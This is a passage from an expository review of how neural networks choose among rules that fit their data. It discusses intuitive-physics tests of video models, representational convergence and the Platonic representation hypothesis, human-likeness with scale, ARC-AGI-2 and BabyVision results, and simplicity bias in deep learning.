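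The researchers concluded that the generators were imitating the most similar training video instead of applying a general rule. To find out what counted as similar, they tested cases where attributes conflicted, much as Geirhos and colleagues did with shape and texture. Colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape. If every ball in training is one colour and every square another, a generator given a ball in the square's colour tends to keep the colour and turn the ball into a square. Colour has no effect on how these objects move, so matching by colour is a poor guide to mechanics. However, the training videos never showed that colour and shape could vary independently.

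### Surprise at impossible events

A network might represent physical regularities that it can't draw accurately. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested this with V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA hides parts of a video and predicts its own internal representation of them rather than their pixels. Using a method from infant psychology, the researchers showed the network pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They measured surprise as the distance between the predicted and actual representations, and counted the network as correct if that distance was larger for the impossible video.

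V-JEPA was correct for 98 per cent of pairs in the IntPhys set, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel, where guessing would give 50. Two language models that accept video and a network that predicted pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a learner can acquire these expectations without the kind of inborn core knowledge Spelke proposed.

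Their detailed results are less uniform. With another version of V-JEPA, training raised the score for object permanence on IntPhys from 51 to 86 per cent. On GRASP, it raised the score for whether objects need support from 58 to 98 per cent, but gave no significant gain for collisions or for whether solid objects can pass through each other. For every network and each property, the researchers also chose the number of past frames that gave the best score. This keeps the comparison between networks fair but makes every score a best case.

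Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested networks on IntPhys2, a newer set of videos with more realistic shadows, objects that hide one another naturally and, in some cases, a moving camera. People in an earlier study had classified 96 per cent of these videos correctly. Neither a huge quantity of training video nor a child's point of view brought a network close to that accuracy. V-JEPA 2 scored 52 per cent after training on more than a million hours of video, the 128-hour network from the earlier experiment scored 54, and a V-JEPA network trained on SAYCam, the recordings from children's head cameras, scored 50.

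The near-perfect score on IntPhys therefore did not extend to the same kind of question in more complicated scenes. The networks could have learned cues particular to simple scenes, but the readout may also have contributed. Su and colleagues found that the surprise values for a possible video and its impossible partner were nearly the same from frame to frame, so a little noise could determine which had the higher average. SAYCam also leaves out what a child feels and does, and Su and colleagues suspect that information about the child's own movements would help.

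### Filming what happens next

Testing how a generator continues a video avoids having to interpret surprise. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed 66 short events, such as a falling chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. Generators received the beginning of each event, or a single frame, and produced the next five seconds. The score measured how closely the pixels and the location, timing and amount of movement matched the real video. The researchers filmed every event twice and defined a score of 100 as the level of agreement between the two recordings.

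The best of eight generators scored 29.5. Sora, made by OpenAI, scored lowest at 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When shown a real video and one of Sora's, a language model identified the generated one only 55.6 per cent of the time. Part of Sora's low score came from changes of camera angle, which are not physical errors. Other errors were clearly physical. For example, when a burning match was about to go into a glass of water, one generator added a candle, which the match then lit. These systems date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't show what newer generators can do.

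Motamed and colleagues give arguments for and against the idea that a network can learn physical laws by watching alone. Predicting the next frame should reward a network for learning how things fall and collide. But a network that only watches cannot push something to see what happens, so it has trouble telling causes from correlations. The identifiability results on interventions give this objection some support. However, videos often show people pushing, dropping and pouring things, and a network could learn from these actions if it can tell what the person changed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats the question as open and concludes that current generators capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce its laws.

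*Apple-π* (July 2026) tries to find where systems fail, using 400 mechanics problems with quantities such as mass and initial speed written on the first frame. A system has to reproduce these numbers, pick out the relevant objects, choose the correct law from four options, show where things will be at a given moment, and finally show the whole motion. The table gives scores out of 1 for three video generators and for GPT Image 2, an image generator that produced a series of still pictures instead of the final video.

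| | Numbers | Objects | Law | Position | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Seedance 2.0 had the highest average of the five video generators tested, 0.473, but scored only 0.389 on problems that combined several laws, such as a ball that rolls down a slope and then flies off the end. Some of the low scores have little to do with physics, because the systems had to write their formulas legibly inside a picture or video. Legibility can't explain the results for GPT Image 2, which usually wrote the right law but scored only 0.41 for the motion that follows from it.

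## Does greater scale narrow the choice?

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, larger video generators and more training videos improved predictions of familiar kinds of motion but helped little outside the training range. Such results are hard to generalize because researchers use "scale" to mean more parameters, more data of the same kind, or more varied data or tasks. These changes affect the choice between rival rules differently.

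### What each kind of growth can do

Adding parameters to a network adds no evidence, and it usually increases the number of rules that the network can represent and the number that fit the training data. In the example of the cats and elephants, a learner that can use only one cue has two rules that fit, one for shape and one for texture. If it can also combine cues, "both are a cat's" and "either is a cat's" fit too, which makes four. But training doesn't pick at random among the rules that fit, so a larger network could have more of them available and still learn the same one almost every time.

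More data of the same kind can only eliminate rules, and it eliminates none of these four if the source never mixes the cues.

More varied data can supply the missing cases. Outline drawings, for example, show an animal's shape without its fur. But varied data can also introduce new cues. If all the drawings show cats and all the photographs show elephants, a network can tell the animals apart by detecting pencil lines.

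Training on more varied tasks mainly constrains a network's internal representation. A network that has to name both outlines and fabrics must represent shape as well as texture. That doesn't determine which it will use to recognise a cat, because all four rules can be calculated from a representation that contains both cues. An extra task eliminates a wrong rule for cats only if it includes inputs on which the rules disagree.

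### Harder tasks, fewer solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins have made the best-known argument that scale narrows the choice. Their contravariance principle holds that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. They used it to explain why networks trained on difficult tasks resemble brains without being trained to. The principle compares easy and hard tasks for a network of fixed size. If the network grows along with the task, the set of solutions need not shrink.

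Cao and Yamins argued informally. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a version for two networks of similar design. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear transformation (plus a constant) turns the activity of one into that of the other. Strong alignment means that individual units match, so that each unit in one network has a counterpart in the other whose activity is proportional to its own. They measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinear response a network must use to solve the task. If a layer has *d* units, and the two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then under some technical conditions

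share of units with a counterpart ≥ *m* / *d*.

If a task needs 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80 per cent of the units have a counterpart. If the layer has 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees only 8 per cent. Adding parameters without making the task harder therefore weakens the guarantee. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if networks with no units to spare match at the last layer, they match at the earlier ones too. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable, but this is a lot to infer from theorems about minimal networks that already match at the output.

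These definitions also compare the networks only on the task's inputs. In pictures of ordinary cats and elephants, a unit that responds to cat shape and a unit that responds to cat fur are active for the same pictures, so they would count as counterparts. A cat with elephant skin would activate only the shape unit. Two networks can therefore be strongly aligned on their training pictures and still rely on different cues.

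### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose more broadly that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even on different kinds of input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and Huh and colleagues think that large networks increasingly represent that world.

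Huh and colleagues suggest three mechanisms by which scale could narrow the choice. The first extends the contravariance principle to data as well as tasks. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and each training example adds a further constraint. The second is capacity, since small networks may be unable to represent the best solution and settle for different approximations to it, whereas large networks can all reach it. The third is that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose that this bias gets stronger with size.

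The simplicity bias matters most for underdetermination, because it would explain how a large network could learn any of a greater number of rules and yet be more predictable. The bias doesn't ensure that the network learns the right rule. A texture shortcut may be simpler for a network to represent than an outline, in which case a stronger bias would make large networks converge on the shortcut.

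In an idealised world, Huh and colleagues can prove that networks converge. They consider self-supervised networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. With ideal training, the similarity that such a network gives to two things *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

similarity = ln [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ].

Suppose cups and saucers each appear in 1 per cent of moments. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.01 per cent of moments. If they appear together in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50 and the similarity is ln 50, or 3.9. If every thing had exactly one word, and people used words together exactly as often as the things occur together, a network trained on text would also learn a similarity of 3.9 for the words "cup" and "saucer".

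Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that language may fail to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Even in the ideal world, the two networks would agree only on how similar things are. The discs are exactly as far apart whether they are described by size and hue or by the rotated variables *A* and *B*, so networks that agree on every distance may still separate different variables.

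To test the hypothesis, the researchers took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented as most similar. For its caption, they found the ten others that a language network represented as most similar. The alignment score is the average overlap between the two lists, counting a picture and its own caption as a match. Better networks of both kinds scored higher. Among 78 vision networks that the researchers compared, those that could solve more tasks were more alike.

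The scores between vision and language reached only about 0.16, meaning that on average about 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on the test's 1,024 pairs. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment hidden by noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Which neighbours do networks share?

Several re-analyses have examined how much of the trend comes from how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two ways larger networks can look more alike by chance. Wider networks represent each picture with more numbers, which inflates some measures of similarity even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks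 allow 144 comparisons and two 32-layer networks allow 1,024, so the best match between deeper networks tends to be higher by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions many times and recalculating the score. Their calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

where the threshold is a level that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

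They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision and a language network. One of their measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, including distant ones. Calibration lowered its correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement or even on how far apart neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is still a moderate trend, so their phrase "largely disappears" is a little strong.

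In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the calibration can hide a trend. The best score among all pairs of layers has a chance level that varies between networks, and subtracting it can lower the scores of larger networks more. In one family of language models, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward trend of −0.85. When they compared networks at a fixed layer, either in the middle or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

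The evidence from neighbours has a different weakness, which is that it comes from only 1,024 pictures, so the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include anything with wheels. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of pictures and captions to 15 million. The share of neighbours that the vision and language networks had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008 among the ten nearest, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest. In a vision network, a car's nearest neighbour might now be another car in the same pose, while in a language network it might be a caption about the same model of car in any pose. Both matches are sensible, but the networks ignore different things, so they have learned different invariants.

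Some of this fall is expected, because the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. Shi and colleagues point out that the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer to the original picture than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so the test compares the networks over shorter distances. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, the agreement stayed stable. But two vision networks, or two language networks, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent of their neighbours in the large collections. The sharp fall between vision and language therefore reflects a real difference in how the two kinds of network organise details, as well as the stricter test.

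Longer captions reduced this difference, but the agreement between vision and language networks levelled off with captions of 100 to 250 words. It was then 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision networks by a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, and 83 to 92 per cent by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between pictures. Vision and language networks evidently both separate cars from dogs, but they differ much more in which cars they place close together.

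*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, a re-analysis from September 2026, argues for a broader kind of agreement. It reports that networks also converge on minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect every item in a collection. But such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language networks shared, so the tree mostly repeats the evidence from nearest neighbours.

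Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continued in newer language models. It did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment with vision worse than the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to predicting ordinary text. They kept the vision network fixed in these comparisons, so a better one might have allowed more alignment, although the levelling off appeared with all four sizes they used.

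### Is it the world or the training data?

Even genuine agreement between models may come from shared training data rather than from the structure of the world. Many large language models train on overlapping collections of web pages, books and computer code. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks on data sets that had anywhere from none to all of their examples in common. The more examples two networks shared, the more similar their representations usually were, even when the researchers measured similarity on pictures of a kind that neither network had seen.

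Another experiment kept the data identical and varied the task. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. In the first condition, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In the second, the two networks' tasks had one attribute in common, such as shape. In the third, both networks had to name the shape, digit and colour together. The networks became more similar as their tasks overlapped more, so shared data can't be the only cause of convergence. But the tasks also became much harder, going from 8 or 10 possible answers to 800. The contravariance principle would also predict more similar networks when tasks are harder, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of more similar tasks.

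Li and colleagues found that the similarity between networks followed the overlap in their training most closely when the networks shared both more data and more tasks, as large commercial models usually do. They compared only small networks of the same design, so their results show that shared data can make networks more similar, but not how strong the effect is in large models.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) argues that comparing vision with language avoids the problem of shared training data, since a photograph and a sentence have no data in common. But it accepts that nobody has fully separated shared training data from shared structure in the world. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to explain the broad agreement they found. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and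 often publish the two together, so a vision network and a language network could both learn the categories that people find worth recording.

Some similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had higher CKA scores than trained ones, and infers that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. The chance inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe might also contribute. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical treatment of the hypothesis, warns that similar patterns may reflect spurious correlations and proposes judging representations by how a system uses them in a task.

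An out-of-distribution test would be one way to do that. Most of the comparisons above used ordinary photographs and captions, and networks that rely on different cues can still find similar neighbours for these.

The theory in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) implies that networks converge on a shared representation if their tasks together cover every underlying dimension along which the data vary. On this theory, the variety of tasks matters more than the number of parameters, and even a very large set of tasks could leave a dimension undetermined if none of them depends on it.

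### Do larger networks see more as people do?

Networks could become more alike without becoming more like people. The clearest evidence that they do become more like people comes from pictures in which shape and texture conflict. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, trained on about 4 billion images, chose shape 87 per cent of the time. People choose it about 96 per cent of the time, and the ResNet-50 in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment chose it only 22 per cent. The transformer and ResNet-50 differ in size, training data and design, so the comparison doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

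In vision-language models, the preference for shape or texture also depends on the question. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found in 2024 that these models often favoured shape more than the vision networks inside them did. By changing only the wording of the prompt, they could move the share of shape answers from 49 to 72 per cent. The model's parameters and training data stayed the same, so it must have represented both cues, and the prompt helped determine which one it reported.

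Comparisons with the brain give mixed results. Yamins and Nayebi start from a repeated finding in vision, hearing and language that the better a network performs its task, the better a weighted sum of its units tends to predict recorded brain activity. In 2024, Abdülkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf tested how far this goes, using more than 600 vision networks trained under controlled conditions. With more parameters and training images, the networks' behaviour kept becoming more like that of people and monkeys, but their match with recordings from the visual system levelled off. Drew Linsley and colleagues had reported in 2023 that the most accurate networks were getting worse at predicting activity in a high-level visual area of monkeys.

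Results for language are similarly split. Richard Antonello and colleagues found in 2023 that as language models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, they got better at predicting brain scans of people listening to stories. In the same year, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models were worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. They suggested that large models have memorised so much of their training text that they predict rare words and names better than human readers do.

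Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) examined several kinds of scale separately in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*. They used 25 photographs, each altered by 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, giving 3,000 distorted copies whose quality people had rated. They measured how far a network's internal numbers for each copy were from those for the original, and then how well the order of these distances matched the order of the human ratings.

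Larger transformers matched people less well. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of image presentations stayed the same. Showing a network the same images more often reduced the match, especially in the largest networks, and so did stronger data augmentation. Varying all of these at once would have suggested that "scale" makes networks less human-like, even though the variety of images had hardly any effect.

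This result is compatible with the rise in shape preference, because recognising an object and judging the quality of a picture call for different invariants. A network that classifies objects benefits from ignoring noise or blur that leaves the object unchanged, and data augmentation trains it to do so. The people in this experiment had to notice the noise and blur. A network can therefore become more like people in how it recognises objects while becoming less like them in how it judges picture quality.

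In 2023, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared how neural networks and people pick the odd one out of three pictures. The networks' agreement with people depended considerably on the networks' training data and objective, but hardly at all on their number of parameters.

Even at a fixed size, a more capable network may have features that people find harder to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed people examples of what activated a network's feature and asked them to click where that feature would respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, people scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for four newer general-purpose networks of the same size, including DINOv2 and CLIP. The networks' performance on other tasks didn't explain these differences.

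### From a million years of video to two

The results above mostly concern networks trained on internet photographs. In 2021 Emin Orhan estimated that the self-supervised methods of the time would need between a million and a billion years of video like that from a child's head camera to recognise ImageNet objects as well as people do.

In 2023 he reached a very different estimate. He trained vision transformers with up to 633 million parameters on as much as 5,000 hours of video, mostly filmed from a person's point of view, and varied model size, hours of video and image resolution together. Extrapolating from the results, he estimated that a network with 2.5 billion parameters could reach roughly human accuracy after 20,000 hours of video at 952 by 952 pixels. Those 20,000 hours equal 2.3 years of continuous recording, or about five years of visual experience for a child who is awake for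 11 hours a day.

The new estimate suggests that a child-sized amount of visual experience could be enough for a general-purpose network. It extrapolates to about four times as many parameters and hours as in the largest experiment behind it, and twice as many pixels along each side. The estimate fell from at least a million years to about two, which shows how much these extrapolations depend on the learning method and on what is scaled up along with the data. The target was accuracy on ImageNet after training on a small number of labelled pictures. A network could reach that accuracy partly by using texture, so it might match people's scores without learning their invariants.

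Later work has supported parts of this picture. In 2024 Orhan trained networks with 633 million parameters to fill in hidden parts of nearly 5,000 hours of human-like video. The networks recognised actions and objects about as well as a network trained on 1,330 hours of short YouTube clips, and they represented objects better than networks that learned from single frames of the same video. Bria Long and colleagues, who collected BabyView, found that their networks improved with more of the children's recordings but still did worse than networks trained on curated data, particularly in vision. None of these experiments combined the network size, image quality and hours of video that Orhan had specified.

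The shortfall was more severe for language. The networks that Lin and colleagues trained on BabyView did much worse than those trained on a similar amount of captioned data, so the difference came mainly from the kind of data. A hundred times as much head-camera video might still help, but that is far more than a child receives. In vision, Aw and colleagues got good results from BabyView without adding data, by changing the prediction task and the readout.

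### Rules from a few examples

Scale might also help indirectly, by giving a network better preferences for choosing among rules it has never encountered. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles published by the ARC Prize Foundation in 2025, tests something close to this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

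A few examples always fit many rules. Suppose every example keeps only one block, which is both the largest and the furthest to the left. If the largest block in the new grid is on the right, the examples support two answers equally well. The designers therefore had members of the public try the puzzles, and kept only those that at least two people solved within two attempts. A puzzle's official answer is the one that people's shared preferences lead to, and a system needs similar preferences to find it.

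OpenAI's o3 model scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent in July 2026. Human testers averaged 60 per cent. Large models can therefore infer rules of this kind from a few examples, and the older objection that they merely repeat familiar patterns is hard to defend for these puzzles.

We can't tell from the two scores which kind of scale was responsible, or how much of the gain came from scale at all. Newer models also spend more computation on each problem, which lets them propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another. They may have practised on similar puzzles too, since the foundation publishes about 1,000 for training and developers can generate more. McCoy and Griffiths showed that such practice can give a network a bias that helps it learn new rules. A model that solves a new puzzle from three examples has already learned from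 an enormous number of other examples, so its success is evidence about the preferences that extensive experience can create, rather than about learning from little experience.

ARC-AGI-2 also removes much of the difficulty of perception. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, each giving the colour of one square. The squares and colours are therefore already separate, much as shape and texture were in the table of cats and elephants.

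BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues introduced in January 2026, gives models pictures instead. Its 388 questions cover skills that young children learn with little help from language, such as spotting small differences, following a line through a tangle and judging how objects are positioned in space. In the first results, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent, below six-year-olds and well below the adult average of 94.1 per cent.

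These results came six months before GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-2, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. But an early 2026 model trained on far more text and pictures than any child sees still had trouble with questions that a six-year-old could answer. Chen and colleagues suspect that such models lose visual details when they turn a picture into something they can reason about in words. The exact path of one line through a tangle is hard to put into words, and captions seldom describe it, so training on more captioned pictures of the usual kind would do little to make a model represent it.

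## Which preferences do learning machines bring, and which do they need?

An image network's preference for texture comes from decisions that engineers make for other reasons, such as how to connect the units or when to stop training. The table gives one mechanism for each main source of inductive bias in a network. The architecture is the network's design, the optimiser is the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the objective is the target of training.

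| Source | One way it favours some rules |
|---|---|
| Architecture | A convolutional network uses the same weights at every position, so it doesn't have to learn separately to detect an ear on the left and an ear on the right. |
| Initial weights | Training changes little once the errors are gone, so a network that starts close to one rule that fits may keep it. |
| Optimiser | Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, gives larger weights to stronger cues. |
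| Objective | Predicting the next frame of a video requires information about motion, which naming an object may not. |
| Data augmentation | Random recolouring during training makes colour a useless cue. |
| Readout | A classifier fitted to a few labelled pictures tends to use whatever differences are largest in the network's internal numbers. |

The optimiser and the initial weights can settle the choice between shape and texture on their own. Take a learner with two weights that calculates

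score = *w*₁ × shape + *w*₂ × texture,

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Suppose texture gives the stronger signal, so an ordinary cat has shape 1 and texture 2, and an ordinary elephant has −1 and −2. The targets are 1 for cats and −1 for elephants, and any weights with *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 1 fit perfectly. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises *w*₂ twice as fast as *w*₁ and stops at 0.2 and 0.4. A cat in elephant skin then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the learner calls it an elephant. If the weights start at 1 and 0, they already fit and never change, and the same animal scores 1. The design, data and optimiser are identical, but the learner ends up with a different invariant.

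Researchers seldom vary one of these sources while keeping the others fixed. For example, networks that generate pictures sometimes seem more human-like than networks that classify them, but they usually also differ in design, size and data. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) changed only the objective. They weighted the reward for modelling the pictures themselves by α and the reward for correct labels by 1 − α. They trained networks with 11 values of α from 0 to 1 and compared them with people on six tests, including one in which shape and texture conflicted. On every test, the most human-like network had an intermediate α, often about 0.5.

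This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If noise rather than the objective determined each winner, all six winners would still be among the nine intermediate networks about 30 per cent of the time ((9/11)^6). The clustering of the winners near the middle is stronger evidence.

### Most random networks compute something simple

A network also has preferences before any training. Give a single unit two inputs, one for shape and one for texture, each 1 if it is a cat's and 0 if it is an elephant's. The unit answers "cat" if *w*₁ × shape + *w*₂ × texture + *b* is above zero. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are random numbers between −1 and 1, the 16 possible rules for the mixed and unmixed animals come up this often:

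| Rule | Number of such rules | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 2 | 27.1% |
| Follow one cue, or do the opposite | 4 | 4.2% |
| Single out one of the four combinations, as in "both are a cat's" | 8 | 2.1% or 4.2% |
| Answer according to whether exactly one cue is a cat's | 2 | 0% |

If all the rules were equally likely, each would have a 6.25 per cent chance. The unit strongly favours rules that ignore its input, and it can't represent the last two rules at all. But it has no preference between shape and texture, since each of those rules has a 4.2 per cent chance. A preference can arise when a network has to calculate the cues from pixels, because one cue may be much simpler to calculate than the other.

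In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did the same with a larger network, which had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and two layers of 40 units. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of inputs and therefore 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions, almost all of which the network could represent. The researchers set its weights at random up to 10 billion times and recorded which function it computed. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function has a chance of about 1.1 per cent and the rarest is some 39 orders of magnitude less likely.

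The common functions were all simple. To measure complexity, the researchers wrote out a function's 128 answers in order and calculated how well a standard method could compress them. They also gave an upper limit on the probability *P* of a function *f* with complexity *K*:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, every additional bit of complexity halves the limit, so 20 additional bits lower it about a million times.

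A function that comes up often in the draws always has a short description. At most eight functions can each come up in an eighth of the draws or more, so anyone who knows the network can identify one of them with three bits, by giving its place on the list of common functions. A function that needs many bits can't be on that list. This argument shows that any functions a network favours must be simple, but not that it favours any. The evidence that networks strongly favour some functions comes from the sampling.

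### Weakening the bias

None of this shows that simplicity bias makes networks generalise, because the same networks might generalise because of some other property. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the bias. They used networks whose units have an S-shaped response curve called tanh, which produce complex functions more often when their random weights are more widely spread.

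Mingard and colleagues trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions (2^64) fit the training examples, and a learner that picked one of them at random would be right on half of the test inputs, on average. The networks with a strong simplicity bias did much better than the others when the correct function was simple. When it was very complex, both kinds did badly, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem.

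Even the weakly biased network strongly favoured simplicity. The researchers estimate that its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which roughly doubles with every additional bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with every bit, the two effects cancel and no level of complexity dominates. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, by a factor of 2^0.8 per bit, functions that are 100 bits more complex are, as a group, 2^20 or about a million times more likely. A learner with this bias can easily find complicated functions that fit the examples but fail elsewhere.

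The researchers also predicted how complex the trained networks' functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied how often random weights produced such functions by the chance that the most accurate of them would fit all the training examples. A function that is wrong for a tenth of all inputs, for instance, would fit 64 examples only about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.9^64). The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks, which suggests that the optimiser had little influence on the choice of function here.

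Weakening the bias also harmed networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 small photographs. These tests are less conclusive because the spread of the weights also affects how signals pass through the layers, and the networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues use simplicity bias to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network generalises better than another.

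### Does a larger network have a stronger bias?

Researchers disagree about whether simplicity bias gets stronger as networks grow. Huh and colleagues supposed that it does. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that once a network can represent nearly all the functions, adding parameters should hardly change how likely each one is. Mingard and colleagues found that their small networks behaved much like a mathematical model of infinitely wide ones.

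Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that larger networks have a stronger bias towards simplicity. He cites evidence that large networks can take up less memory than small ones when compressed after training, and that larger language models generate simpler sequences. He calls the reason an open question, but tentatively suggests that adding parameters creates many more settings that fit the data, and that the settings that generalise well multiply faster than those that don't.

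Both sides could be right, because they measured different things. A modest change in bias would be hard to see among probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, but it might matter in a trained language model. How a network grows also makes a difference. Adding layers to Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks made them generalise worse when their weights were widely spread.

Wilson's broader point is that a network doesn't need to be small to avoid complicated rules. He distinguishes hard biases, which exclude some rules altogether, from soft ones, which only rank them. His main example is fitting a curve to points with the formula *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² and so on, up to *x*^15. Allowing nothing above *x*² is a hard bias. A soft bias allows every power but adds a penalty, such as

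2*w*₁² + 4*w*₂² + 8*w*₃² + …,

that makes higher powers more expensive. If the points lie on a straight line, the penalty favours the line. If they follow a complicated curve, enough points will outweigh the penalty. In tests on three curves of varying complexity, the formula with a penalty did as well as or better than both the short formula and the long one without a penalty, whatever the number of points.

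Experiments by Mingard and colleagues support this view. The researchers excluded functions above a certain complexity and then gradually raised the limit. Once the limit passed the complexity of the correct function, the error of a learner that chose at random among the permitted functions rose steadily. The error of the strongly biased network hardly changed, because the network seldom chose the additional functions.

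### When the simple rule is wrong

Whether a simplicity bias helps depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by changing the activation function, the curve that turns a unit's total input into its output. The usual choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers defined their curve by the heights of about 50 points, which a program adjusted. For each version of the curve, the program trained a new network from random weights, measured its errors on separate examples and changed the heights to reduce them.

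The new curves barely improved the sorting of images into categories. Starting from ReLU, the program found a slightly smoother curve that engineers already use. The new curves helped considerably when the same networks had to output the category's number as a quantity, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. They also helped with tables of data, where a small change in the input, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On addition that starts again from zero after 26, the way a clock restarts after 12, networks with a new curve learned about ten times as fast. The better networks on these tasks usually computed more complex functions, so ReLU's bias toward simple functions had been limiting their performance.

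Another experiment gave the networks two cues that agreed during training, as the shape and texture of ordinary animals do. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either was enough to determine which of ten labels was correct. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit. When only the photograph indicated the label, it was right about 10 per cent of the time, which is chance. Replacing ReLU with a curve that the program had adjusted for photographs made the network rely on the photographs more.

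But the program chose that activation function using examples in which only the photograph matched the label. The information about which feature to use therefore came from new data, and the activation function carried it into later training. With long enough training, the networks also went back to relying mainly on the digits.

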